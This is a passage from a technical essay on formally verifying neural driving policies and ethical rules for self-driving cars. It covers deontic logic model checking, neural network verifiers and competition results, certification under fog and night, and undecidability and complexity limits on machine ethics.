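3. It passes what remains to Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to check whether the formula holds.

A positive result shows that a system that maximises the reward perfectly will behave as required, but a trained network often doesn't maximise it perfectly. To check what the network does, a verifier would have to replace the optimal policy in step 1 with the network's own choices.

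If the optimal policy fails the check, a second algorithm repairs it. It calculates how a small change in the probability of each action would affect both the chance of meeting the obligation and the reward. While that chance is below the threshold, the algorithm changes the policy to raise it. Once the chance is high enough, the algorithm raises the reward instead. The drone's best possible reward was 142, and the repaired policy earned almost 120 while keeping the chance of avoiding the playground around 75%. Averaging the two kinds of change raised that chance to close to 100%, but the reward fell below 110.

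The researchers also tested the repair on 24 random 12-by-12 grids, where the agent had to discover the rewards and was obliged to avoid certain squares. During training, a filter called a shield blocked actions that would break this obligation. Without the repair, the agent never broke the obligation during training, but its chance of meeting the obligation fell below 20% on average once the researchers removed the shield, because the agent had not learned to comply without it. With the repair, the chance rose towards the required 75% but on average levelled off below that. Anyone who verifies a car that has such a filter should also test the policy without the filter.

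These systems have far fewer states than a car would. The drone can act in 16 states of its grid, so the repair adjusts 64 probabilities, four for each state. The largest model, of a cart balancing a pole, has 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Checking an obligation on it took 20 to 25 seconds on an old laptop. Four numbers describe the cart and pole, so 50,000 states allow roughly 15 values for each number. The parade float case involves at least five moving bodies. With two numbers for each body's position and two for its velocity, a grid that also allowed 15 values per number would have about $3 \times 10^{23}$ states, not counting camera input.

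The verdict applies to the model, so the model also has to match the network. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe models of this type as accurate abstractions of neural policies, but they built their cart model from the movements of a cart that acted at random, and their experiment measured how long checking took. Neither the random movements nor the timing is evidence that the model would reproduce a trained network's choices. In a car, the model might treat two camera images as the same state when the network would brake for one and swerve for the other, and a check of the model would not detect this. Engineers can avoid the problem by proving properties of the network directly from its parameters, though such proofs have their own limits.

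Repair raises a similar difficulty. In these experiments, the algorithm could change what the agent did in one state without affecting any other. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training it to behave differently beside a parade float could also change how it passes a cyclist.

### Can this logic express a duty that does not come from value?

In both versions of the logic, the car ought to bring about whatever its best actions guarantee, where the best actions are those with the most valuable results. The prohibition on redirecting danger does not follow from the value of results, because breaking it would save lives on average under the risks assumed here.

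If an engineer builds the duty into the values by subtracting a finite penalty for redirecting danger, the duty disappears when enough people are at risk. This penalty is the exchange rate $k$ from the attempt to weigh theories against each other.

The logic's account of agency doesn't help much either. Its operator for deliberately ensuring something can't separate harming people from letting them come to harm when a collision is certain under every option. The operator applies when an action guarantees a result that the car could have avoided. A car that brakes in lane guarantees that it hits the two people, and it could have avoided this by swerving, so it counts as deliberately ensuring that collision just as much as a swerving car ensures the other. Geisslinger and colleagues would agree with this, since they see no default path for a car. Schmidt would not, and she would have to add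 her distinction to the model by hand.

The repair algorithm comes closer. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat ethical obligations as non-negotiable, and the algorithm enforces the formula without changing the reward. Designers could therefore require, for any moral reason, that the car almost never exposes a bystander to serious risk. However, by the logic's definition, the repaired agent still does not have the obligation it now meets, because the policy with the highest reward would still break it. The duty comes entirely from the formula the designers wrote, and the symbol for "ought" adds nothing to it.

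This may be good enough for verification, since a checker only has to confirm conduct, as with Wright's duties of right. Deontic logic is also well suited to duties that arise from earlier failures. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, a medicine cabinet ought to be full, and if it isn't, somebody ought to order more. The parade float case has the same structure, since the car ought to have approached at 37 km/h or less and, because it didn't, now ought to do something else. The logic can express both duties and record that the first was broken, but an engineer still has to supply the second.

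## Proving that a neural driving policy stays within a rule

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked logical obligations on a finite model of an agent's world, so their result holds for a trained network only if the model matches that network. Neural network verification instead works directly on the network, treating it and its parameters as one long formula and trying to prove that a rule holds for every input in a set.

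The rule has two parts. The input set $X$ describes the situations it covers, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. The output condition describes the permitted results $Y$, for example steering angles between −2° and 2°. If $f$ is the network, the claim to prove is

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A verification program proves the claim, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it.

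### A network with two neurons

Most networks in this field consist of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Each one takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a toy steering policy with one input $s$, the thickness of the fog, which runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). It has two neurons, and its output $y$ is the number of degrees by which the fog shifts the steering:

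$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 4s-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 4s-2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose the rule is that fog may never shift the steering by more than 1.2° in either direction. A tester who tries fog levels of $s = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$ gets shifts of 0°, 1° and 1°. These are all acceptable, but they don't show whether the policy also follows the rule at untested values such as $s = 0.37$. Bound propagation instead passes the whole range of $s$ through the network, layer by layer.

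The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, $4s-1$ goes from −1 to 3, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3. Likewise, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule, because they combine the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, and no single thickness of fog produces both.

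Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on $s$ by enclosing it between two straight lines. Over this range, $h_1$ is never above $3s$ or below $4s-1$, and $h_2$ is never above $2s$ or below $4s-2$. So

$$y \le 3s - (4s-2) = 2 - s \le 2, \qquad y \ge (4s-1) - 2s = 2s - 1 \ge -1$$

The widely used algorithm CROWN works this way, and a refinement called α-CROWN also searches for better lower lines. For example, three quarters of $4s-2$ also lies below $h_2$, and using it as the lower line gives $y \le 3s - (3s - 1.5) = 1.5$. Using half of $4s-1$ as the lower line for $h_1$ gives $y \ge -0.5$.

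An upper bound of 1.5° still doesn't prove that $y$ stays within 1.2°, so the program splits the range at $s = 0.5$. In the lower half, $4s-2$ is never positive, so $h_2$ is zero and $y$ lies between 0 and 1. In the upper half, both neurons are active, and $y = (4s-1) - (4s-2) = 1$. The two halves cover every thickness of fog, so the rule holds.

| Method | Bounds on the shift | Proves the 1.2° limit? |
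|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2° to 3° | No |
| Straight lines | −1° to 2° | No |
| Straight lines, improved | −0.5° to 1.5° | No |
| Straight lines after one split | 0° to 1° | Yes |

A program can split the input range, as here, or treat a neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. In a method called branch and bound, the program repeats this until the bounds are tight enough or it finds a counterexample.

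### Why exact proofs can take too long

Every neuron that can be either active or inactive within the input set may double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Better programs skip most of them, but probably no program can always do so, because deciding whether a ReLU network can break a rule somewhere in an input set is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

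The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, we have to make a list of statements true, each of the form "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For that statement, add the neuron

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\bigr)$$

which is 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every statement is true. Inputs such as 0.5 would be a way to cheat, so a second output adds up $x_i - \max(0,\ 2x_i - 1)$ over the variables. This is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. Now take the rule "the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero". The network breaks it exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that settled every such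 rule quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

This describes the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing programs settled all 100, while another settled only 18. The competition also includes 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three programs completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each.

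A safety team therefore can't know beforehand whether a proof will take a minute or a century. It can make success more likely by using a smaller network, choosing a narrower input set or training the network to be easier to verify. NP-completeness is a milder obstacle than undecidability, because an exact method always finishes given enough time.

### What the leading programs can verify

The competition gives each program a network, a rule and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing is a poor strategy. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 1,430.2 and the French program PyRAT scored 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs are converging on the same method, which combines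 linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again lists α,β-CROWN first among 13 programs, but the ranking below it has changed. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

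The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty, as some of α,β-CROWN's results show:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
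| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% |

The strong result on VGGNet-16 is limited because some of its 18 questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers, which use the type of architecture behind language models, had two or three layers, and the organisers of that test had removed the easiest questions. The difficulty depends on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive within the input set, so even a small network can be hard to verify over a wide set of images.

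The benchmark closest to driving was discouraging for a different reason. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of its 45 questions about whether small pixel changes could make a network misread a traffic sign, and did not prove robustness for any. The counterexamples are useful to a safety team because each is an actual image that the network gets wrong.

Reported proofs can also be wrong. One benchmark, designed by the team behind α,β-CROWN, has a counterexample for every question, so any "proof" must be false. NeuralSAT still reported 12 proofs and the German program CORA reported 18, and both received points for them. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the program NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 questions, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200. So at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflict with a counterexample. This may be because NNV has a mode for larger networks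 that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. The 2026 organisers responded by replaying every counterexample in a fixed software environment. A car's computer also rounds numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail there when the margin is tiny. A safety team should therefore ask for some margin, run more than one verification program, and find out what arithmetic each proof assumes.

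### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Small independent pixel changes describe bad weather poorly. A set of pixel changes wide enough to produce a night-time image also produces countless images that no camera could take, and a network will fail on some of them. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) avoided this problem in *Testing Between the Test Cases* by describing each condition with a single number.

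The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The network steered using one front camera while an ordinary controller held the speed at 20 mph (32 km/h). For each road, one policy was trained in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

To keep the networks small enough to verify, the researchers used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher". The teacher had learned from a rule-based path follower, which also supplied corrections whenever the teacher drifted off the path. Only the students had to be verifiable. The highway students had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, while the arterial students had 50,944 and 101,888 because smaller networks could not drive the arterial. To add capacity, the researchers widened the layers rather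 than adding more, because deeper networks with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser.

The simulator then rendered pairs of images from identical camera positions, one clear and one in the degraded condition. The input set for each position is the blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The image is clear at $s = 0$ and has full-strength fog at $s = 1$, and the set includes every strength in between. As in the toy policy, the verifier handles one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels.

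The output condition came from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves a car sideways by

$$\frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

where $v$ is its speed, $L$ the distance between its axles and $T$ the time for which the error lasts. The researchers set $T$ to 1.85 s, based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and kept that value for the arterial. The largest tolerable error is then 0.84°.

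CROWN bounded how far the degraded image could move the network's steering from its output on the clear image. It computed a bound for one position every 1.6 seconds of driving, with the range of $s$ cut into 16 pieces. Ghalan and colleagues averaged these deviations over the lap and counted a policy as certified if the average could not exceed 0.84°, even when the fog had a different strength at every position. With 133 positions on the arterial, trying ten strengths at each would take $10^{133}$ combinations. The certification calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one case in the simulator.

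They compared the verdicts with laps driven in each condition at full strength:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
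| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

In ten of these twelve cases, the proof result matches how the policy drove. All four policies also passed in clear conditions, but that certificate is uninformative because the method measures deviations from the clear image, and clear conditions have none.

Both disagreements concern the same policy, the one that learned all conditions on the arterial. It drove cleanly in fog and at night, and no single strength of either condition pushed its average error past the limit. But when the strength could vary from place to place, the error reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Specific sequences of strengths produce these errors, so they are not an artifact of loose bounds. The simulator could not have produced such a sequence for fog because it applies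 fog evenly along the road. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to change every 14 m in the way that most misleads the network.

On the arterial, the policy trained only in clear conditions had an average error of 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun. A verifier who checked only the rendered images would have certified it in both. Its worst errors came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at $s = 0.41$ in fog and 1.87 times at $s = 0.60$ in low sun. Testers who assume that the most severe conditions are the most dangerous could easily miss these errors.

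Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate failures explain why the policy left its lane in both conditions. This seems doubtful to me, because all the laps took place at full strength, where the average error was within the limit. The excess in fog is also small. If the researchers had set $T$ to 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s, the 1.01 would have fallen below 1.

The averaging is a more likely explanation. An error of ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions lasts about three seconds, long enough to take the car out of its lane, but adds only 0.15 of the limit to an average over 133 positions. The researchers averaged because judging each policy by its worst single frame rejected some that drove well. As a result, a certificate is a proof about the average steering error, not a proof that the car stays in its lane. The certified policy in low sun on the arterial came close to showing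 this difference when it drifted 2.19 feet from the centre, the whole 0.668 m.

The blends also need checking. An image halfway between day and night shows the road in half daylight with the headlights at half strength, which may not resemble dusk. The researchers had already rejected a formula for fog because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, even though the images looked similar. They also left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, and two fixed images cannot represent it.

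### What an ethical rule would need

Lane keeping has the advantage that nobody disputes what counts as failure. A proof about the parade float would also need an output condition, and how hard the condition is to write depends on the ethical theory. The prohibition on redirecting danger requires the car to brake in its lane, so the condition is a simple limit on the sideways positions in the planned trajectory.

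A consequentialist or contractualist condition requires comparing the risks of braking, swerving towards the motorcyclist and swerving into the wall, so the verifier would have to attach a risk model to the network and prove a property of the two combined. This is technically possible. The designers of one competition benchmark took networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid and attached the formulas that calculate how badly a plan breaks the grid's physical limits. α,β-CROWN settled 91.3% of the questions in that benchmark. A proof about the float would still depend on the accuracy of the risk model.

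These two theories also have a problem that the prohibition avoids. Minimising expected deaths, for example, requires the car to brake in lane until the risk to each person ahead passes 0.225, and then to swerve towards the motorcyclist. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so if the input set runs smoothly from low-risk to high-risk images, a policy that outputs a single trajectory must also produce every trajectory in between, including half-swerves that might hit both the people on the road and the motorcyclist. Training cannot make such a policy meet the condition for every input in the set. A planner that scores several candidate trajectories and takes the best can switch directly from one to another, so a consequentialist has reason to prefer that design.

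Defining the input set is the harder part. We can describe the parade float in a sentence, but a verifier needs the set of all camera images that the scene could produce, with different clothes, postures, light and debris. No equation turns a description of a scene into pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image from a few numbers. In its driving example, a car in CARLA approaches a stopped vehicle, and the generator turns the distance and speed into a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels. The controller chooses how hard to brake, a formula updates the distance and speed, and the cycle repeats for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The verifier bounds the whole loop and checks that the car never hits the vehicle ahead and stops close behind it.

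This gives a proof about a sequence of decisions, which Ghalan and colleagues did not attempt, but it holds only for the generated images. When Geng and colleagues ran the loop with the simulator's own images, the car's distance and speed differed from those in the generated version by an average of 4.45% of their range. The proof can also take a long time to compute. For one small set of starting conditions in the braking example, simple intervals took 0.13 s, while CROWN took 98 s and gave bounds on the outcome that were about eight times tighter.

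A generator for the parade float scene would need many more inputs than distance and speed, including the positions of five people and the movement of the motorcycle. Someone could build one, and a verifier might prove that a small policy brakes in lane across a modest range of such scenes. But the proof would cover only overturned floats, and the team would have commissioned it only after thinking of that case.

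Nobody can describe "all dilemmas" in this way. Whether a scene is a dilemma depends on the rules in force and on facts the image may not show, such as how well the brakes work or whether somebody is standing behind a wall, so identical images can come from a dilemma and from a harmless situation. A team could train another network to recognise dilemmas and define the set as whatever it flags, but the proof would then not cover any dilemma that network missed, and it is most likely to miss the unforeseen ones.

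An input set can still contain situations that nobody had in mind. For example, no one listed the $10^{133}$ combinations of fog on the arterial. A verifier could even use the set of all possible images, which includes every dilemma a camera could record. The only rules that make sense for that set are ones that ignore the content of the scene, such as a maximum steering angle at 50 km/h. This limit would hold beside the float, but it would also stop the car from swerving into an empty lane, and engineers can enforce it with one line of ordinary code after the network.

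A more promising approach is to verify only the planning part of the policy, if it has a separate input for the objects around the car. The ACAS Xu networks can be verified partly because they take five numbers as input instead of an image. If the input is a list of positions and speeds, "two people in the lane within 12 m and a motorcyclist in the other lane" can be written as a few inequalities, and the same inequalities apply whether the people are beside a float, a fallen tree or anything else. The proof would assume that the car has detected everybody correctly.

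This approach also suits the German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's old format for rules could not compare several runs of the same network, and that a new version introduced in 2026 removes such restrictions. A verifier could therefore try to prove that a planner chooses the same trajectory for two scenes that differ only in a pedestrian's age. The proof would cover every position and speed in the set, whereas a tester can compare only the pairs of scenes they run.

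### The distance to current planners

The networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified are much smaller than current planners. On the highway, the student networks took a single image of 84 by 28 pixels as input, and all four controlled only the steering. Most of the recent systems that Guan and colleagues survey take images from several cameras and plan a whole trajectory. α,β-CROWN settled fewer than two thirds of the questions on a set of small vision transformers, and *DRIFT*, with 255 million parameters, is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest of them. EMMA produces its text plan one piece at a time, and each piece influences the next, so a verifier would have to bound a long chain of outputs.

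Guan and colleagues judge that formal verification of such policies is "much less developed than empirical benchmarking", and that public evidence consists mostly of test scores. Their survey leaves out proprietary systems that disclose too little detail, so a manufacturer may have verified more in private. A regulator can ask any manufacturer that claims such a proof for the exact network, input set and output condition, all of which are needed to tell what the proof covers. If the car runs a teacher network, for example, a proof about a student distilled from it is not evidence about the teacher.

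Guan and colleagues suggest checking the network's output instead of verifying the network itself. The network proposes a trajectory, and a small conventional program rejects it if it leaves the road, breaks the speed limit or comes too close to a collision. Engineers can prove properties of such a program far more easily than those of a network. If the program rejects a trajectory, the car might brake cautiously instead.

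Beside the parade float, every trajectory endangers somebody, so a strict collision check would reject them all and the car would fall back to braking in its lane, as the prohibition on redirecting danger requires. The engineers could prove that the car will brake this way whenever it detects the people in time, but they may have chosen the fallback without considering that it means favoring one ethical theory over another.

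## What no proof can cover

Faster computers and better algorithms may eventually make it possible to verify today's planners. Several writers argue that some limits would remain, because no general method can settle certain questions about programs, or because no finite list of rules can capture what morality requires. The theorems about programs are correct, but they limit the verification of a driving policy less than these writers suggest. Missing rules are the more serious problem when a car meets a situation nobody anticipated.

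### A trolley case that no algorithm can always solve

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, describe four versions of the trolley problem:

- **No right answer.** A trolley is heading for a group of children, and you can only divert it towards some workers.
- **An open future.** The trolley is heading for a safe track. A villain stands at the switch, and you can stop her from diverting it towards the workers only by shooting her. She is about to change her mind, but nobody can know that yet.
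- **Missing information.** She pulls the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. You don't know this, so you may shoot her needlessly.
- **No algorithm.** She has written the software for a new automatic switch. A guard must detain her if any input would make the software send a trolley towards people working on the track, and must otherwise release her. She hands over the complete source code, and the software is deterministic.

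In the last version, exactly one choice is right, and the guard has all the information needed to work it out. But no algorithm would let a robot guard choose correctly for every program the engineer might hand over. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

Their argument relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program that examines any program, determines whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. If we gave this new program its own code, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

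The engineer can promise that her software responds quickly to every input, which seems to avoid the problem. Englert and colleagues therefore ask whether a particular instruction is dead code, meaning that no input ever makes the program execute it. They prove that no algorithm can decide this for every program, even if each program is guaranteed to finish within $c \cdot n + c$ steps on any input of length $n$, for a known number $c$. The proof turns any halting question into a question about dead code:

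1. Take any program $B$ and an input $y$ for it.
2. Write a program $A$ that contains both. When $A$ receives an input of length $n$, it simulates the first $n$ steps of $B$ running on $y$.
3. If $B$ stops within those steps, $A$ executes a special instruction, such as sending the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise $A$ finishes without executing it.

Every run of $A$ is short. If $B$ stops after a million steps, an input of a million symbols triggers the special instruction, and if $B$ never stops, no input triggers it. Anyone who could always recognise dead code could therefore solve the halting problem.

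The robot guard is a verifier, because it must check somebody else's software. Englert and colleagues also give a road example, in which terrorists have tampered with convoys of self-driving cars and army drones must inspect each car's program to find the malicious ones. By contrast, a car approaching the parade float can choose among its three options without predicting what an arbitrary program will do. The result therefore matters more for approving the car than for the car's own choices.

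### What a verifier can still prove

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use the theorem to judge marketing claims. The theorem rules out a tool that can decide whether every possible driving program is ethical, but it does not rule out a manufacturer's much narrower claim to have a proof about one network.

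*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI models in general, then explains why the theorem does not apply to ordinary neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If its input has $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a verifier could in principle try them all.

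A limit on running time is not enough to make verification decidable. The programs in the dead-code proof also finish quickly, but the question about them is undecidable because their inputs can be arbitrarily long. A camera image has a fixed size, so the number of possible images is finite, though checking them all is infeasible. A greyscale image of 84 by 28 pixels, the size that Ghalan and colleagues used on the highway, has about $10^{5664}$ possible versions if each pixel has 256 levels of brightness. Verification programs handle whole ranges of images at once, but the problem is still NP-complete, so the obstacle for a network like this is computing time.

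Undecidability can return if a design removes one of the limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every network in an idealised class of transformers, whether some input produces a given output. The question becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length or if the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, but deciding the worst cases remains extremely slow. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) finds the same pattern for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

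A planner such as EMMA, which writes its plan as text, should therefore have a maximum length for both its input and its plan. Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can also disappear if engineers run a network in a loop until its own output ends the loop, but a limit on the number of steps restores it.

Regulators can also work around undecidability by rejecting every program that comes without a proof. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof always ends, whereas a search for one may not. However, regulators will reject some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them.

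An algorithm that fails on some programs may still succeed on most. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, in one model of computation, a single algorithm can solve the halting problem for nearly all large programs. This result is of limited use here because most of those programs soon run off the end of their memory tape, and driving software is nothing like a randomly chosen program. Englert and colleagues leave open how rare the hard cases are, and point out that the answer depends on how we encode programs. We can't infer from either result how often a verifier would fail on road situations.

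### Machines that learn their morals

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to machines that infer moral principles from data. The example is a drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has already locked its course onto an airbase when civilians gather around the target. If its new calculation never finishes, the drone will carry out the strike by default.

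Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that determines in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The essay argues that the halting problem rules out such a machine, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will decide, and that an agent that may fail to decide is not a moral agent. It applies this conclusion to every system that learns its moral knowledge from data, including neural networks.

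The conclusion doesn't follow for a network of fixed size. The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the drone's engineers need one only for the program they installed. If that program is a fixed network, they already know every calculation ends. If it is a planner whose calculations vary in length, they can set a time limit and choose what happens when time runs out, which could be aborting the strike or, for a car, braking in its lane.

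Passamonti could reply that a time limit guarantees an action but not a moral decision, because the machine may not have taken the new information into account. That is a reasonable objection to calling the drone a moral agent, but a verifier needs to know what the machine will do, and can check the default action like any other.

The essay's more convincing argument is that nobody can read a machine's learned knowledge well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. But this would be a problem even if every calculation were certain to finish.

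### How much computation ethics requires

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines consequentialist, rule-following and learning agents and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The paper relies mostly on existing theorems about planning, probability, logic and learning. Those theorems are solid, but applying them to ethics requires further assumptions.

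Suppose a consequentialist agent can look up the value of any outcome. Finding the best of $n$ single actions takes $n$ look-ups. Finding the best combination takes $2^n - 1$, because two actions that are good separately may be bad together. If the order matters too, four actions allow 64 plans and twenty allow about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$.

A real agent also has to predict the outcomes. Roff modelled the self-driving car as a partially observable Markov decision process. Finding the best policy for such a process is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, and PSPACE-complete if it is fixed. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

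Rules can make the agent's task much easier. Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check a plan against deontological rules grows linearly with the size of the problem, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. But somebody must first find the rules. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" works only if the agent recognises X and if Y is right in every instance of X.

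Stenseke also reports that satisfiability, or whether any possible model makes a formula true, is undecidable for a logic of agency used to build deontic logics. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas worked on an easier problem, and their program could check in seconds whether an obligation holds in one finite model.

For learning agents, a standard result gives the number of examples that are enough to choose a good rule from a set of candidates:

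$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With a million candidates, an error rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence, about 18,400 examples are enough. This assumes that one candidate is correct and that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Parade floats may be so rare in that distribution that a policy gets every one wrong and still has an error rate below 0.1%.

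| Agent | Proved | Assumed when applied to ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Finding the best plan or policy can be extremely slow or undecidable | The agent has to find the very best action, often over a long future |
| Rule-following | Satisfiability is undecidable in some logics of agency | The agent has to solve such problems in general |
| Learning | No learner does well on every possible task | Moral cases could follow any pattern at all |

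Stenseke draws a looser analogy with Rice's theorem, suggesting that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral terms mean. But people can disagree about a term even when each of their definitions is decidable. If one safety team defines a serious risk as anything above 1% and another as anything above 5%, a computer can easily apply either definition.

The theorems are also about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and the parade float problem is small. Three actions and five people give fifteen risks, and a computer can apply any of the rules considered so far almost instantly, so the hard part is knowing which rule to apply. Stenseke accepts that a complexity analysis offers little insight into a self-driving car's moral competence unless it is based on that car's capacities.

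### Rules that nobody wrote

A proof that the car meets its specification is still valid if the specification lacks a rule it should contain. Software can find some of these gaps by searching for situations where the rules conflict or permit every action. It can't find a gap where the existing rules give a clear but wrong answer, because nothing in the specification contradicts that answer.

Moral particularism is the view that right and wrong do not depend on general principles. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. He compares this with ordinary evidence. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

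Geisslinger and colleagues' cost function can discount the risk to people responsible for the danger. Suppose a woman runs into the road against a red light to pull a child out of the way. The function could discount the risk to her because she knowingly broke a rule and created a danger, but most people would think she deserves at least as much protection as anyone else.

An engineer could add an exception for rescuers, but would then have to decide whether it covers someone who runs out to save a dog, or who wrongly believes that a child is there. An exception for anybody with a good reason would cover all these people, but the planner can't measure whether a reason is good. The engineer can either write a rule whose conditions a machine can measure, which will probably need more exceptions, or write one that needs no exceptions because it leaves the moral judgement to whoever applies it.

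Stenseke uses a salad bar to explain why combinations are hard to evaluate. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each taste good but be horrible together, so you can't judge a salad by rating its ingredients one at a time. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and judging one per second would take 34 years. If particularism is right and the moral importance of each feature in a road scene depends on the others, reviewers would face about as many cases with thirty features that can each be present or absent. Most combinations probably need no special rule, but the reviewers don't know in advance which ones do.

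In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so they must have picked up some pattern. A particularist can reply that the pattern may be too complicated to write down as principles. Even if there is a pattern, a verifier can't use it as a specification if it exists only in people's trained judgement.

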